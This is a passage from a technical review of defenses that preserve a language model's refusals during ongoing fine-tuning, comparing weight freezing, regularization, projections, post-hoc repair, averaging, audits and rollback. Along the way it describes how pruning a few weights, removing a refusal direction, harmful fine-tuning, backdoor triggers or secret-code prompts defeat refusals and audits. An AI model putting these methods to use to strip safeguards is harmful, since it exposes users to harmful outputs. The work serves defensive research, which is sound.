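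Training on rewards needs more changes. Huang and colleagues tested Lisa only with supervised fine-tuning and say they don't know whether it extends to training on human feedback. A provider could have the model answer stored harmful requests and reward refusals, much as Meta's experiment used a separate safety reward alongside users' hearts. The provider could also train the model to match the original model's outputs on stored prompts, which requires no reward. Either way, the provider would have to choose the balance between safety training and user training again, because gradients from rewards can differ greatly in size from gradients from imitation.

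Mixing in safety data did little in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, which is the most direct evidence on feedback. Their model recognized gullible users from background information that ordinary safety examples don't contain. This is the case of $c = 0$ in the one-weight example. A provider that trains on ratings might get better results by writing several versions of each safety example, in which users with different backgrounds make the same request.

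## Freezing or restricting the weights that carry refusals

Replay repairs refusals while training wears them down. A provider could instead try to keep training from changing the safety-critical parameters, the weights that refusals depend on most. If this preserved refusals, it would be close to ideal for live updates, because the provider could choose the weights before release and never need to look at a user's message. There is fairly good evidence that a small share of the weights matters most and that a provider can find it, but refusals often disappear even when those weights don't change.

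### Finding the safety-critical parameters

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, borrowed scores from pruning, the practice of shrinking a network by deleting weights it hardly needs. One of these scores, SNIP, estimates how much the loss would change if a weight $W_{ij}$ became zero:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\big|\,W_{ij}\cdot\nabla_{W_{ij}} L(x)\,\big|$$

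Here $D$ is a set of harmful requests paired with refusals. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, while a weight of 0.01 with the same gradient scores 0.002. Another score, Wanda, needs no gradients and multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its inputs.

A high-scoring weight may also serve general abilities, since a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. When Wei and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring weights from Llama-2-7B-chat, it stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% to about 35%. They therefore scored the weights again on ordinary instructions and selected those in the top $q$% for safety but outside the top $p$% for general use. Deleting fewer than 3% of the weights, chosen this way, raised ASR from 0 to over 90% and kept accuracy above 50%.

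Low-rank analysis gave a similar result. It looks for directions in a layer's output instead of individual weights. With $\Pi^s$ as the projection onto the directions that matter most for refusals and $\Pi^u$ as the projection onto those that matter most for general use, the part of a weight matrix $W$ that serves only refusals is

$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\,W$$

Deleting this part for just six safety directions, out of 4,096, raised ASR to 71% and left accuracy at 58%.

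In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared whole layers and found that a small block in the middle of the model was crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. Freezing these layers during fine-tuning preserved safety much better than training every weight, and it took less computation.

### Training around frozen weights

Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores in Llama-2-7B-chat, then fine-tuned the model on a few harmless examples from Alpaca. The table shows the resulting attack success rate (ASR).

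| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing noticeably lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only with 10 examples, and ASR was still 23% with two-thirds of the weights frozen. With 50 or more examples, freezing made little difference. The frozen weights were those with the highest raw safety scores, so freezing 9.6% of the weights may have missed some that serve only refusals, but freezing 67.3% probably covered nearly all of them. ASR counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, which may overstate the harm, but this affects every row.

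The deletion experiments show that refusals need these weights, but not that these weights are enough. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is stronger than its compliance signal, which is 1. A frozen weight of 2 multiplies an input of 1.5 to give a refusal signal of 3, so the model refuses. If training changes earlier layers so that the input falls to 0.4, the refusal signal drops to 0.8 and the model complies, even though the frozen weight hasn't changed. Training could also leave the refusal signal at 3 and raise the compliance signal to 4 through other weights. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways of this kind.

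LoRA is an extreme case because it freezes every original weight, but the product of the adapter's two matrices can still change each weight's effective value. Antonelli and colleagues' LoRA attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time when the training data included examples or a target answer. To protect particular weights, a provider would have to compute the full product and zero the corresponding entries, which loses much of LoRA's efficiency, so it is simpler to leave adapters off whole layers.

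Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, a paper from the ICML machine learning conference, blame redundancy. A large model has so many weights that training can reach the same harmful answers in many different ways, so blocking some of them achieves little. They supported this with three tests on Llama-3.1-8B, none of which froze chosen weights:

- They trained on harmful examples with a penalty on the distance from the original weights. Between steps 60 and 600 the distance hardly changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, but the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%. Harmless training without a penalty moved the weights by more than 2.
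- They penalized changes in the activations of every layer. Between steps 120 and 480 the activations stayed about equally far from the original ones, while the harmful score rose from 12% to 59%.
- They shrank the adapter to $\Delta W = BA^{\top}$, where $A$ is a random vector that stays fixed and only the vector $B$ can change. All eight random choices of $A$ gave a harmful score above 65%.

The eight adapters in the last test had almost no overlap (cosine similarities below 0.01), which Lu and colleagues take as evidence of many independent routes to harm. But the overlap of two such adapters is $(B_i^{\top}B_j)(A_j^{\top}A_i)$, and two random vectors $A_i$ and $A_j$ with thousands of entries are almost always nearly perpendicular. The overlap would therefore be small even if all eight adapters had learned the same $B$ and so pushed the layer's output in the same direction. The test shows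 that a provider can't list all the harmful weight changes, but not whether those changes have similar effects inside the model.

### Anchoring the model's final state

Lu and colleagues' own defense, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), ignores how the weights change and restricts what comes out of the last layer. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final hidden state $h$ with a fixed vector $w_t$ for each token, so that the score of token $t$ is $h^{\top}w_t$. However the inner weights change, a different word can only come out if $h$ changes. SBR stores the original model's $h$ for $K$ harmful questions $x'_k$, called anchors, and penalizes any movement away from it:

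$$L = L_{\text{user}} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert h_\theta(x'_k) - h_{\theta_0}(x'_k)\rVert^2$$

With eight anchors and 10% harmful data, SBR's harmful score averaged 5.7% across four kinds of ordinary data. The average was 70.7% without a defense, 62.3% with Booster, 52.5% with Lisa and 25.1% with DeepAlign. Task performance matched that of undefended training. On AlpacaEval, where Antibody and Booster did poorly in their own papers, SBR's harmful score was 6.2%. A single anchor reduced the score on film reviews from 67.8% to about 6%, and the protection lasted through 50 passes over the data. Eight anchors added 7% to the training time.

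The penalty's effect depended heavily on the layer. When Lu and colleagues applied it at layer 2 of 32, the harmful score was 76.8%. The score was still 55.9% at layer 30 and fell to 5.8% only at the last layer. They conclude that later layers can rebuild a harmful answer even when the penalty holds an earlier layer in place.

One reason for caution about these results is that Booster's standard settings may not have suited Llama-3.1. Its harmful score on film reviews was 59.8% here, compared with 8.3% in its own paper, which used another model. Another reason is that Lu and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. They explain the success of a single anchor by showing that other harmful questions lie close to it, at an average squared distance of 2.5, while film reviews, which they used as harmless inputs, lie further away, at 6.8. A harmless question about killing weeds would probably lie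 much closer to the anchor than the film reviews do, so SBR might affect it too.

The penalty applies at the end of the question, so it directly controls only the first token of the answer. An attacker might get around it by training on answers that open with a refusal and then comply. Lu and colleagues did not test this attack, but they did test a backdoor, and SBR kept the harmful score to 4.7% with the trigger present.

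### Penalties and projections

Other methods allow the important weights to move but make it harder. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an older technique from continual learning, penalizes each weight's movement in proportion to its importance:

$$L = L_{\text{user}} + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}}\big)^2$$

$F_i$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's safe answers are to weight $i$. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight by 0.2 adds 0.2 to the loss if $F_i = 10$ but only 0.002 if $F_i = 0.1$. Freezing is the limiting case in which $F_i$ is infinite for the chosen weights and zero for the rest. EWC has the same weakness as freezing, because many weights with a small $F_i$ can still move a long way.

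Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, restrict the direction of an update instead. Their method needs two versions of the model, one from before alignment and one from after it. For each weight matrix, the difference between them gives an alignment direction and a projection:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad P = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the overall size of $V$. Safe LoRA replaces an update $\Delta W$ with $P\Delta W$ if the cosine similarity between the two is at or below a threshold $\tau$. It leaves updates that mostly follow the alignment directions unchanged.

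Safe LoRA's formula can miss an update that reverses alignment. For example, if alignment raised a single weight from 1.0 to 1.5, then $V = 0.5$ and $P = 0.5$. An update of −0.5 would undo the alignment completely, but its cosine similarity to $P\Delta W = -0.25$ is 1, so Safe LoRA leaves it unchanged. In a large matrix the cosine can be lower, but such an update still lies entirely within the space that Safe LoRA treats as safe. $V$ also includes everything else the model learned between the two versions, such as following instructions.

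*SaLoRA* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach to Safe LoRA, which steers updates toward the directions of past alignment. SaLoRA steers them away from the directions that refusals already use. It finds the strongest directions $U$ in a layer's outputs on harmful prompts with safe responses, and adds a fixed module $I - UU^{\top}$ that keeps the adapter out of those directions. *CSULoRA* (2026) keeps Safe LoRA's approach but weakens the parts of an update that don't follow alignment instead of removing them.

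Alssum and colleagues tested EWC on harmless data and Safe LoRA on data with 10% harmful examples, in the same experiments as the replay methods. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Task | Harmless data, no defense | Harmless data, EWC | $p = 0.1$, no defense | $p = 0.1$, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.0% | 44.8% | 76.7% | 24.4% |
| Film reviews | 6.2% | 1.6% | 78.3% | 72.4% |
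| Code | 46.4% | 8.7% | 86.9% | 35.5% |

EWC's good result on code is misleading because accuracy on the coding test fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. The penalty protected refusals there partly by preventing the model from learning. Safe LoRA reduced accuracy only slightly but did little to preserve safety on film reviews. This contrasts with Hsu and colleagues' own report that it kept models about as safe as the original even after training on purely harmful data. DER, which replays the original model's outputs, kept ASR below 6% on all three tasks at the same harmful ratio.

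The results over successive tasks are also mixed. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied Safe LoRA to the adapters from their three-task experiment, with $\tau = 0.5$. For Llama-3-8B, average ASR fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, still well above the original model's 5.8%. Refusals of the hardest harmless prompts rose from 11.1% to 43.7%, but the original model had refused 72.4% of them, so the projection may just have restored some of its old behavior. For Mistral-7B, ASR was slightly higher with Safe LoRA (72.4%) than without it (69.6%).

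Raising the threshold to 1.0 in one Mistral sequence lowered ASR from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the model's original 52.1%. But that setting projects practically every update, and $P$ can shrink updates as well as redirect them (in the one-weight example, it would halve them). The model may therefore have returned to its old ASR because it lost most of what it had learned. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't test this, since they didn't measure task performance with Safe LoRA. They also trained each adapter before applying any projection, whereas a live system would train each update on weights that had already been projected.

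### SafeAnchor and successive domains

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, designed a method for models that adapt to one domain after another. (Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to *Safety Anchor*.) It combines a projection, a penalty and occasional replay:

1. Before training, the system computes gradients on 500 stored examples, which include both refusals and helpful answers to harmless prompts. For each adapter layer, it keeps the directions that account for 90% of the Fisher information. About eight directions per layer were enough. They form the columns of a matrix $V$.
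2. During training, it removes most of the part of each user gradient $g$ that lies along these directions:

$$\hat g = (I - VV^{\top})\,g + \alpha\,VV^{\top}g$$

3. A further penalty discourages changes in the model's outputs on the stored examples, relative to the model from before the current domain.
4. After each domain, the system measures the refusal rate on 200 other harmful prompts. If this has fallen more than 5% below the original rate, the system trains for 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and data from the current domain. It can repeat this once.
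5. It then computes the safety directions again, merges them with the old ones and discards the weakest.

The coefficient $\alpha$ is zero in layers that matter greatly for safety and closer to 1 elsewhere. For example, if $g = (3, 4)$, $\alpha = 0.25$ and the only safety direction is $(0, 1)$, the corrected gradient is $(3, 1)$. Unlike A-GEM, which removes one conflicting direction at a time, SafeAnchor protects several directions, even when the current gradient doesn't conflict with safety.

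Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on medicine, law and code, then extended the series to finance and science, with 5,000 harmless examples per domain. The table gives a safety score out of 100 after training on each domain.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
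| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

After training on three domains, SafeAnchor kept 93.2% of the original score, and its average task score was only 1.3 points below that of undefended training. Safe LoRA scored 61.3 at that stage, and EWC scored 52.1. Results were similar for Mistral-7B, and the order of the first three domains made little difference.

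The projection produced most of the safety gain. A strict version, with $\alpha = 0$ everywhere, raised the safety score from 44.2 to 79.6 but lowered the task score from 62.5 to 58.3. Relaxing it raised the safety score to 82.4 and the task score to 60.8. The output penalty then added 1.3 points of safety, and the refusal check with its corrective replay added 1.5. The check triggered replay at most three times in 15 domain updates.

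The safety score averages a refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a score for lack of social bias, so a fall of 6.2 points could in principle come entirely from a fall of 18.6 points in refusals. The refusal check makes such a large fall unlikely, but the share of refusals kept could still differ from the 93.2% of the score that was kept. The training data was also entirely harmless, so SafeAnchor may be good at preventing accidental erosion but unable to withstand a hostile user. Guo and colleagues report no test of over-refusal.

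The score still fell by about two points per domain. A user who types 50 messages a day takes 100 days to supply 5,000, so at the same rate per message a personal adapter would lose about seven points in a year. A shared model that trains on 5,000 messages an hour would lose two points an hour and reach zero in about two days. This extrapolation is probably too pessimistic, since the experiment trained on each example three times and every domain was new. But a rate of loss that is acceptable for a few planned updates could still be far too high for continuous ones.

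### Masks and projections on live updates

A fixed mask, which marks the weights that training may not change, is practical for live updates. It works without inspecting the data, adds almost no delay, and can be used with any training loss, including rewards and next-word prediction. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that it would reduce the damage from a very small update but not from a larger one, so it is best suited to per-request updates. In their experiment, freezing was almost useless against training on 100 examples, which a user who types 50 messages a day would supply to a personal adapter in two days.

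A mask can also go out of date, because the role of a weight can change even if its value doesn't. SafeAnchor's score after three domains was 85.2 when Guo and colleagues updated the safety directions and 80.1 when they didn't. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado provide indirect evidence from activations. In the original Llama-3-8B, removing the refusal direction eliminated 69% of refusals. After training the model on three tasks with stored refusals mixed in, they measured the direction again. Removing it then eliminated only 6% of refusals, although the model still refused nearly every harmful prompt. Refusals had apparently come to depend on something else. A provider that combines a mask with replay could therefore be protecting weights that no longer matter much for refusals.

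Recomputing the mask requires only the provider's own data, but it takes time. On two data-center GPUs, SafeAnchor took about 12 minutes per domain to find the directions and 5 minutes to check refusals. That would fit into an hourly schedule for a shared model of the same size. For a million personal adapters, it would take about 287,000 hours every night, so a provider might recompute each adapter's mask only once every few months. Per-request updates avoid this problem if they all start from the same blank adapter, because SafeAnchor's directions refer to the adapter's own weights.

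For updates that accumulate, SBR looks more promising than a mask because its anchors always refer to the original model and don't depend on which weights carry refusals, but it hasn't been tested on a long series of different tasks. For a per-request update on a 20-token message, eight anchor questions of the same length would multiply the work by nine, while one would only double it.

Some test-time methods already freeze most of the network. The system of Tandon and colleagues changes only some layers in the last quarter, and methods with fast weights change even less. If the layers crucial for refusals are in the middle, as Li, Yao and colleagues found, these updates don't change them. But training a small part of the network can still be enough to remove refusals. In Lu and colleagues' test with random vectors, the trainable vector for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights would have only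 4,096 numbers, or 0.02% as many.

Training the last quarter of the layers may also be a bad choice. The harmful score of 55.9% with the penalty at layer 30 suggests that changes to the final two layers can cause much of the damage. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the penalty covered only the anchor questions and the earlier layers could change as well, but it is a reason not to assume that freezing the middle layers protects refusals. If the method also changes the output vectors $w_t$, the reasoning behind SBR no longer applies, because a fixed hidden state could then produce different words.

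A provider can measure the risk for its own design before release by training only the designated part on harmful examples and counting the training steps until refusals fail. A system that takes 128 steps to read a long document would need a much larger margin than one that takes five.

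## Repairing, averaging and rolling back weights after training

Even SafeAnchor lost about two points of safety with each new domain. With post-hoc realignment, the provider accepts that training may do some damage and repairs the weights afterwards. This doesn't slow training or require the provider to inspect what users typed. But the method assumes that training ends before use begins, with enough time in between for a repair.

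### Removing the weights that matter most for harmful answers

Defenses such as Vaccine and Lisa weaken when the provider fine-tunes with a high learning rate or for many passes, which some tasks need. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, therefore designed a repair that uses only the finished weights $\hat w$:

1. The system runs the fine-tuned model on 2,000 harmful questions with harmful answers, the dataset $D$.
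2. It computes the Wanda score of each weight $\hat w_j$ from its inputs $X_j$:

$$h_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X \in D} |\hat w_j|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

3. It sets the highest-scoring weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged:

$$\tilde w = (1-m)\odot\hat w$$

Here $m$ is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for all others. A weight of 0.5 whose inputs have an average size of 2 scores 1, while a weight of 0.1 with the same inputs scores 0.2.

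The score depends on how the finished model processes harmful text, so it matters little how the weights got their values. The table shows the harmful score of Llama-2-7B under mild and severe fine-tuning. In the mathematics rows, 20% of the examples were harmful.

| Fine-tuning | No defense | Lisa | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 5% harmful | 76.7% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| Film reviews, 50% harmful | 80.2% | 72.1% | 64.5% |
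| Mathematics, learning rate 0.000001 | 70.3% | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Mathematics, learning rate 0.001 | 79.8% | 77.3% | 68.8% |
| Mathematics, 1 pass | 76.5% | 55.4% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics, 40 passes | 78.7% | 75.0% | 63.6% |

Antidote's scores vary much less than Lisa's, but they are still high. Averaged over five harmful ratios on film reviews, Antidote only lowered the harmful score from 73.5% to 60.9%. This is partly because the model wasn't very safe to begin with. It scored 52.8% even when trained at a learning rate so small that it learned almost no mathematics. Measured from that level, Antidote reversed more than half of the increase in harmful score.

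Antidote also removed some useful learning. Accuracy on film reviews fell by about two points on average, but accuracy on mathematics fell from 21.9% to 16.1% at the default settings. On AlpacaEval, where Booster and Antibody did poorly, Antidote lowered the harmful score from 73.8% to 60.5%, while accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. This result is more encouraging for a chatbot, although a harmful score of 60.5% is far too high for release.

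The harmful dataset contributed little to the repair. The average harmful score was 67.4% when Huang and colleagues computed the weight scores on harmful data and 68.5% when they used harmless data. Choosing weights by size alone, with no data, gave 72.1%, compared with 69.3% using 1,000 harmful examples. Much of the repair may therefore come from removing weights that matter for all kinds of text, which would explain the damage to mathematics. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in their deletion experiments by excluding weights that also scored highly on ordinary instructions.

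### Repairs that use the aligned model as a reference

Antidote only deletes weights. Many other repairs, like Safe LoRA, use the difference between the models from before and after safety alignment. In its simplest form, the provider adds a multiple of this difference to the fine-tuned weights:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

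Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) write in *SafeTune*, a software library for measuring and repairing lost safety, that this type of repair takes seconds and needs no training. They note that researchers disagree about whether safety occupies its own part of the weights. If it doesn't, adding the difference will change other abilities too.

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Safety Continual Projection for Fine-Tuned Large Language Models without Retraining*, edit fewer weights. Their method, MSCP, scores each neuron $j$ in a layer by its weights and its average activation $o_h$ on $H$ harmful prompts:

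$$C_j = \Big(\sum_i W_{ij}\Big)\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} o_h\Big)$$

The method selects neurons that score highly on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. It selects more of them from layers about a third of the way through the network, where aligned models begin to separate the two kinds of prompt. It then applies a projection like Safe LoRA's, but only to the adapter weights of those neurons.

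MSCP changed 5.4% of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned on Alpaca. This lowered the average harmfulness rating from 2.94 to 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse from 55% to 14%. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics, that share fell only from 58% to 45%, and accuracy dropped by one point.

The provider can repeat the projection when a new kind of harm becomes a concern. Han and colleagues first projected with general safety data, then with data on animal abuse, child abuse and terrorism. The average harmfulness rating across six categories fell from 1.84 to 1.40 after the general projection and to 1.15 after the other three. Answer quality, judged against the fine-tuned model's answers, showed no steady decline. But the share of privacy requests that the model did not refuse, which had dropped from 34%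 to 14%, rose to 36%.

All four projections acted on the same fine-tuned model, with no new training in between. MSCP avoids projecting a neuron twice by checking whether its weights still match those of the original fine-tuned model. After another night of user training, almost every weight would differ, so the provider of a personal adapter would need a separate record of which neurons it had already repaired.

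*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes taking the direction in the original model's activations that controls refusal and writing it back into the fine-tuned weights. This is the reverse of an earlier attack, which removed that direction from a model's weights to make it comply with harmful requests. The repair might not work after long training, however, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results suggest that refusals may no longer depend on that direction.

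A provider can also leave the damaged weights alone. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a method that measures how fine-tuning changed a model's activations and generates a small classifier for that model. The classifier triggers a refusal for harmful prompts and lets the fine-tuned model answer the rest. It cut harmful responses from 19–31% to below 1%, and task accuracy stayed within 1% on average. This could suit frequent updates, because generating the classifier takes no training. But the updates would keep weakening the underlying model's safety, so a harmful prompt that got past the classifier would be increasingly likely to succeed.

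### Averaging toward the original weights

Averaging is a simpler way to undo part of the training. The provider keeps a share $\beta$ of the original weights and takes the rest from the trained ones:

$$\theta = \beta\,\theta_0 + (1-\beta)\,\theta_T$$

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tested averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original weights $\theta_0$ on Llama-2-7B-Chat after harmless fine-tuning. An equal mixture appears to have brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 3%, while the quality of ordinary answers changed little. They attribute this to the shape of the loss, because refusals failed before general ability did when they added random noise to the weights. If moving partway back to $\theta_0$ undoes more of the safety damage than of the useful learning, averaging can improve safety with little loss of useful learning.

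Their main method averages during training instead. After each step, it updates an exponential moving average of the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{EMA},t} = \eta\,\theta_{\text{EMA},t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

In this formula, $\eta$ is the share of the old average, not the learning rate. The moving average lowered ASR from 15.96% to 2.70% after training on Dolly and from 18.46% to 3.08% after training on Alpaca. Scores on a 10-point conversation test fell from 4.46 to 4.33 for Dolly but rose from 4.98 to 5.38 for Alpaca. The method needed no safety data.

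It is not clear why the averaging worked so well. The setup gives $\eta$ as 0.1, while a later comparison lists the same 2.70% under $\eta = 0.25$. Even at 0.25, the newest weights make up 75% of the average, and after ten steps the share of the original weights is $0.25^{10}$, or less than one in a million. If training continues from the averaged weights, each step is 25% shorter, as it would be with a lower learning rate. Kim and colleagues did reach 4.62% on Dolly just by tuning the learning rate, batch size and similar settings, but steps that are 25% shorter seem too small a change to explain a fall to 2.70%. The code may differ from the printed formula, so a provider should reproduce the result before relying on it.

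A moving average also gradually forgets the original model. With nightly updates and $\eta = 0.99$, the original weights would make up less than 3% of the average after a year. Mixing in the fixed weights $\theta_0$ every night would limit the drift permanently. If each night's training moves a weight by $u$ in the same direction and the provider then applies $\beta = 0.1$, the weight settles at a distance $d$ from its original value, where

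$$d = 0.9\,(d+u), \qquad d = 9u$$

Drift therefore stops at nine nights' worth of movement, but the same limit applies to useful learning. Something the user taught the assistant once, 30 nights ago, would retain only about 4% of its original effect on the weights.

MagMax, which Alssum and colleagues included in their comparison, merges weights after training and decides separately for each one. It starts from the base model $\theta_0$ before safety alignment and computes the change $\Delta_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$ after alignment ($t=1$) and after user training ($t=2$). For each weight $i$, it keeps the larger change:

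$$\theta_i = \theta_{0,i} + \lambda\,\Delta_{t^*,i}, \qquad t^* = \arg\max_t |\Delta_{t,i}|$$

Suppose alignment raised a weight from 0 to 0.5 and $\lambda = 1$. If user training then lowered it to 0.2, MagMax restores 0.5, but if user training lowered it to −0.6, MagMax keeps −0.6. The merge therefore does not undo a strong reversal of alignment.

| Harmless task | ASR, no defense | ASR, MagMax | Task accuracy, no defense | Task accuracy, MagMax |
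|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.0% | 16.0% | 24.8% | 22.8% |
| Film reviews | 6.2% | 2.2% | 95.4% | 90.4% |
| Code | 46.4% | 9.3% | 20.7% | 14.6% |

MagMax made the model much safer but cut its accuracy on code by almost a third. Replaying the original model's outputs with DER kept ASR below 1% on all three tasks and reduced accuracy less on film reviews and code. Alssum and colleagues didn't test MagMax on poisoned data. Because MagMax keeps the largest change to each weight, one extreme update from a hostile group could survive every later merge in a long series of shared updates. Clipping each user's influence before the merge would reduce this risk.

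### Finding time for a repair

A fine-tuning service can repair a customer's model before anyone uses it. Repair with Antidote added about two and a half minutes to a 1.7-hour job. With live updates, the time available for repair depends on the kind of update.

Two and a half minutes is much too long for a per-request update, and there is nothing to repair afterwards because the system discards the weights. Averaging is still practical because it takes almost no time. If the update trains a blank adapter, the system can multiply the adapter's effect by 0.5 before it answers. For a small update, this would probably halve both the benefit and the harm, so it would be useful only if protecting refusals mattered more than keeping the update's full benefit to the answer.

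The provider can repair a personal adapter between sessions. Running Antidote on a million adapters every night would take about 40,000 hours of computing time, so it would make sense to test them all and repair only those that fail. *TRACE* (2026) also argues for light repairs because repeating full alignment for every customized model takes too much computation. It finds that the tradeoff between safety and usefulness in existing repairs varies between users' models, so one repair strength may not suit every adapter.

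When a shared model trains on user inputs, it has no natural break between training and use, so the provider has to create one by testing and repairing the model on a schedule.

Suppose the provider tests every $N$th version before release, and a fault is equally likely to begin in any of the $N$ versions. If it begins in version $k$, then $N-k$ faulty versions serve users before the test. The average is

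$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(N-k) = \frac{N-1}{2}$$

or about $N/2$. With hourly updates and one test a day, faulty weights serve 11.5 versions on average. A chatbot that receives a million inputs a day would answer about 480,000 of them with those weights. Testing every version before release ($N=1$) reduces this number to zero, provided that the test never misses a fault.

### Audits before release

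*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured how often such a test succeeds. Claude Sonnet 4 had access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and rated the danger of the fine-tuning job from 0 to 10. It could question both models, run a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts and write code. It audited eight models trained with known attacks and five trained on harmless data, 20 times each.

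With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The benchmark alone caught 19.4%. Many of the attacks only work if the user asks in a particular way, such as in a secret code, so a standard list of harmful prompts doesn't reveal them. The auditor could learn the code from the training data and then use it to question the model.

These rates are fairly uncertain because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. When the auditor couldn't write code, it caught 4.2% of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate but 59.5% at 5%. One or two unusually high ratings of harmless models could account for this jump.

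If each test catches a fault with probability $d$, and the tests are independent, the average number of faulty versions that serve users rises to

$$\frac{N-1}{2} + N\,\frac{1-d}{d}$$

For $N = 24$, this is about 30 versions at a detection rate of 56.2%, and 111 versions, or more than four days, at 19.4%. The real figures could be higher, because an attack that evades one audit will probably evade the next.

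The audit suits a personal adapter best, since one user supplied all its data. In a shared model, the auditor would have to find a hostile group's examples among those of many other users. Egler and colleagues found it difficult to detect an attack by reading individual examples when it made up 1% of a dataset. They also assume that the model was harmless before training, which may not be true if the starting model is yesterday's version.

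As with the perplexity check, false alarms do little harm, because the provider can keep using the earlier weights. The audit should also include harmless requests to catch over-refusal. Seth and colleagues, for example, report over-refusal separately from the refusal rates they average over seven sets of test prompts.

### Repair compared with rollback

When a test finds a fault, the provider can also restore an earlier saved version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. The provider already knows how the restored weights behave, whereas repaired weights need another round of testing. But rollback discards everything the model has learned since that version.

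Antidote's mathematics results give a rough idea of the trade-off, if the nearly untrained model stands in for the saved version.

| Choice | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the fine-tuned model | 77.8% | 21.9% |
| Repair it with Antidote | 65.3% | 16.1% |
| Restore the earlier weights | 52.8% | 4.3% |

The repair undid half the damage and kept about two-thirds of the learning, while rollback would undo all the damage but lose all the learning. For most services, a partial repair of a serious fault would not be safe enough. The provider could roll back first and then try to repair the faulty version offline, as long as users can wait for the lost improvements.

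Saving more versions means the provider loses fewer good updates when it rolls back. If it saves only the version that passed yesterday's test, it loses all 24 hourly updates since then, although on average 11.5 of them came before the fault. If it saves every version, it can find the first faulty one in about five tests by testing the middle version and repeatedly halving the range. At two bytes per weight, saving 24 versions of a model with 8 billion weights takes 384 gigabytes. Personal adapters take more space in total, because 30 nightly versions for a million users, at 40 megabytes each, come to 1,200 terabytes.

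This search works well for a sudden fault that stays in the model, but slow drift is harder to handle. Suppose ASR rises by 0.1 percentage points every night, and the provider raises an alarm if a new version is at least 3 points worse than the previous one. The alarm never sounds, but ASR rises by 36.5 points in a year. Comparing each new version with the original model would trigger the alarm after 30 nights.

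Even then, going back one night would improve ASR by only 0.1 points, and undoing two-thirds of the damage would mean discarding 20 nights of learning. Repair or averaging makes more sense here, since no single update is responsible. The provider should also keep one old, thoroughly tested version permanently, because if it deletes everything older than a month, slow drift can eventually affect all the saved versions.

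Rollback doesn't remove the cause of a fault either. If hostile users are still sending the same data, or the reward still favors bad behavior, the restored model will probably deteriorate in the same way. The provider would need to find and exclude the data that caused the fault, or change the reward, before training resumes.

### Wear from repeated repairs

A live system may need hundreds of repairs, and there is some evidence that repeated repair makes models less capable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, trained models alternately on harmful answers and on safety data. Over successive rounds, the models became less useful, and both the harmful training and the repair became less effective.

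This experiment was harsher than ordinary use because every round included a deliberate attack on refusals. Its repairs also consisted of further training, whereas Antidote and MSCP edit the weights directly. The results therefore don't show whether other kinds of repair have this effect, or how much ability a model would lose over a year of ordinary conversations.

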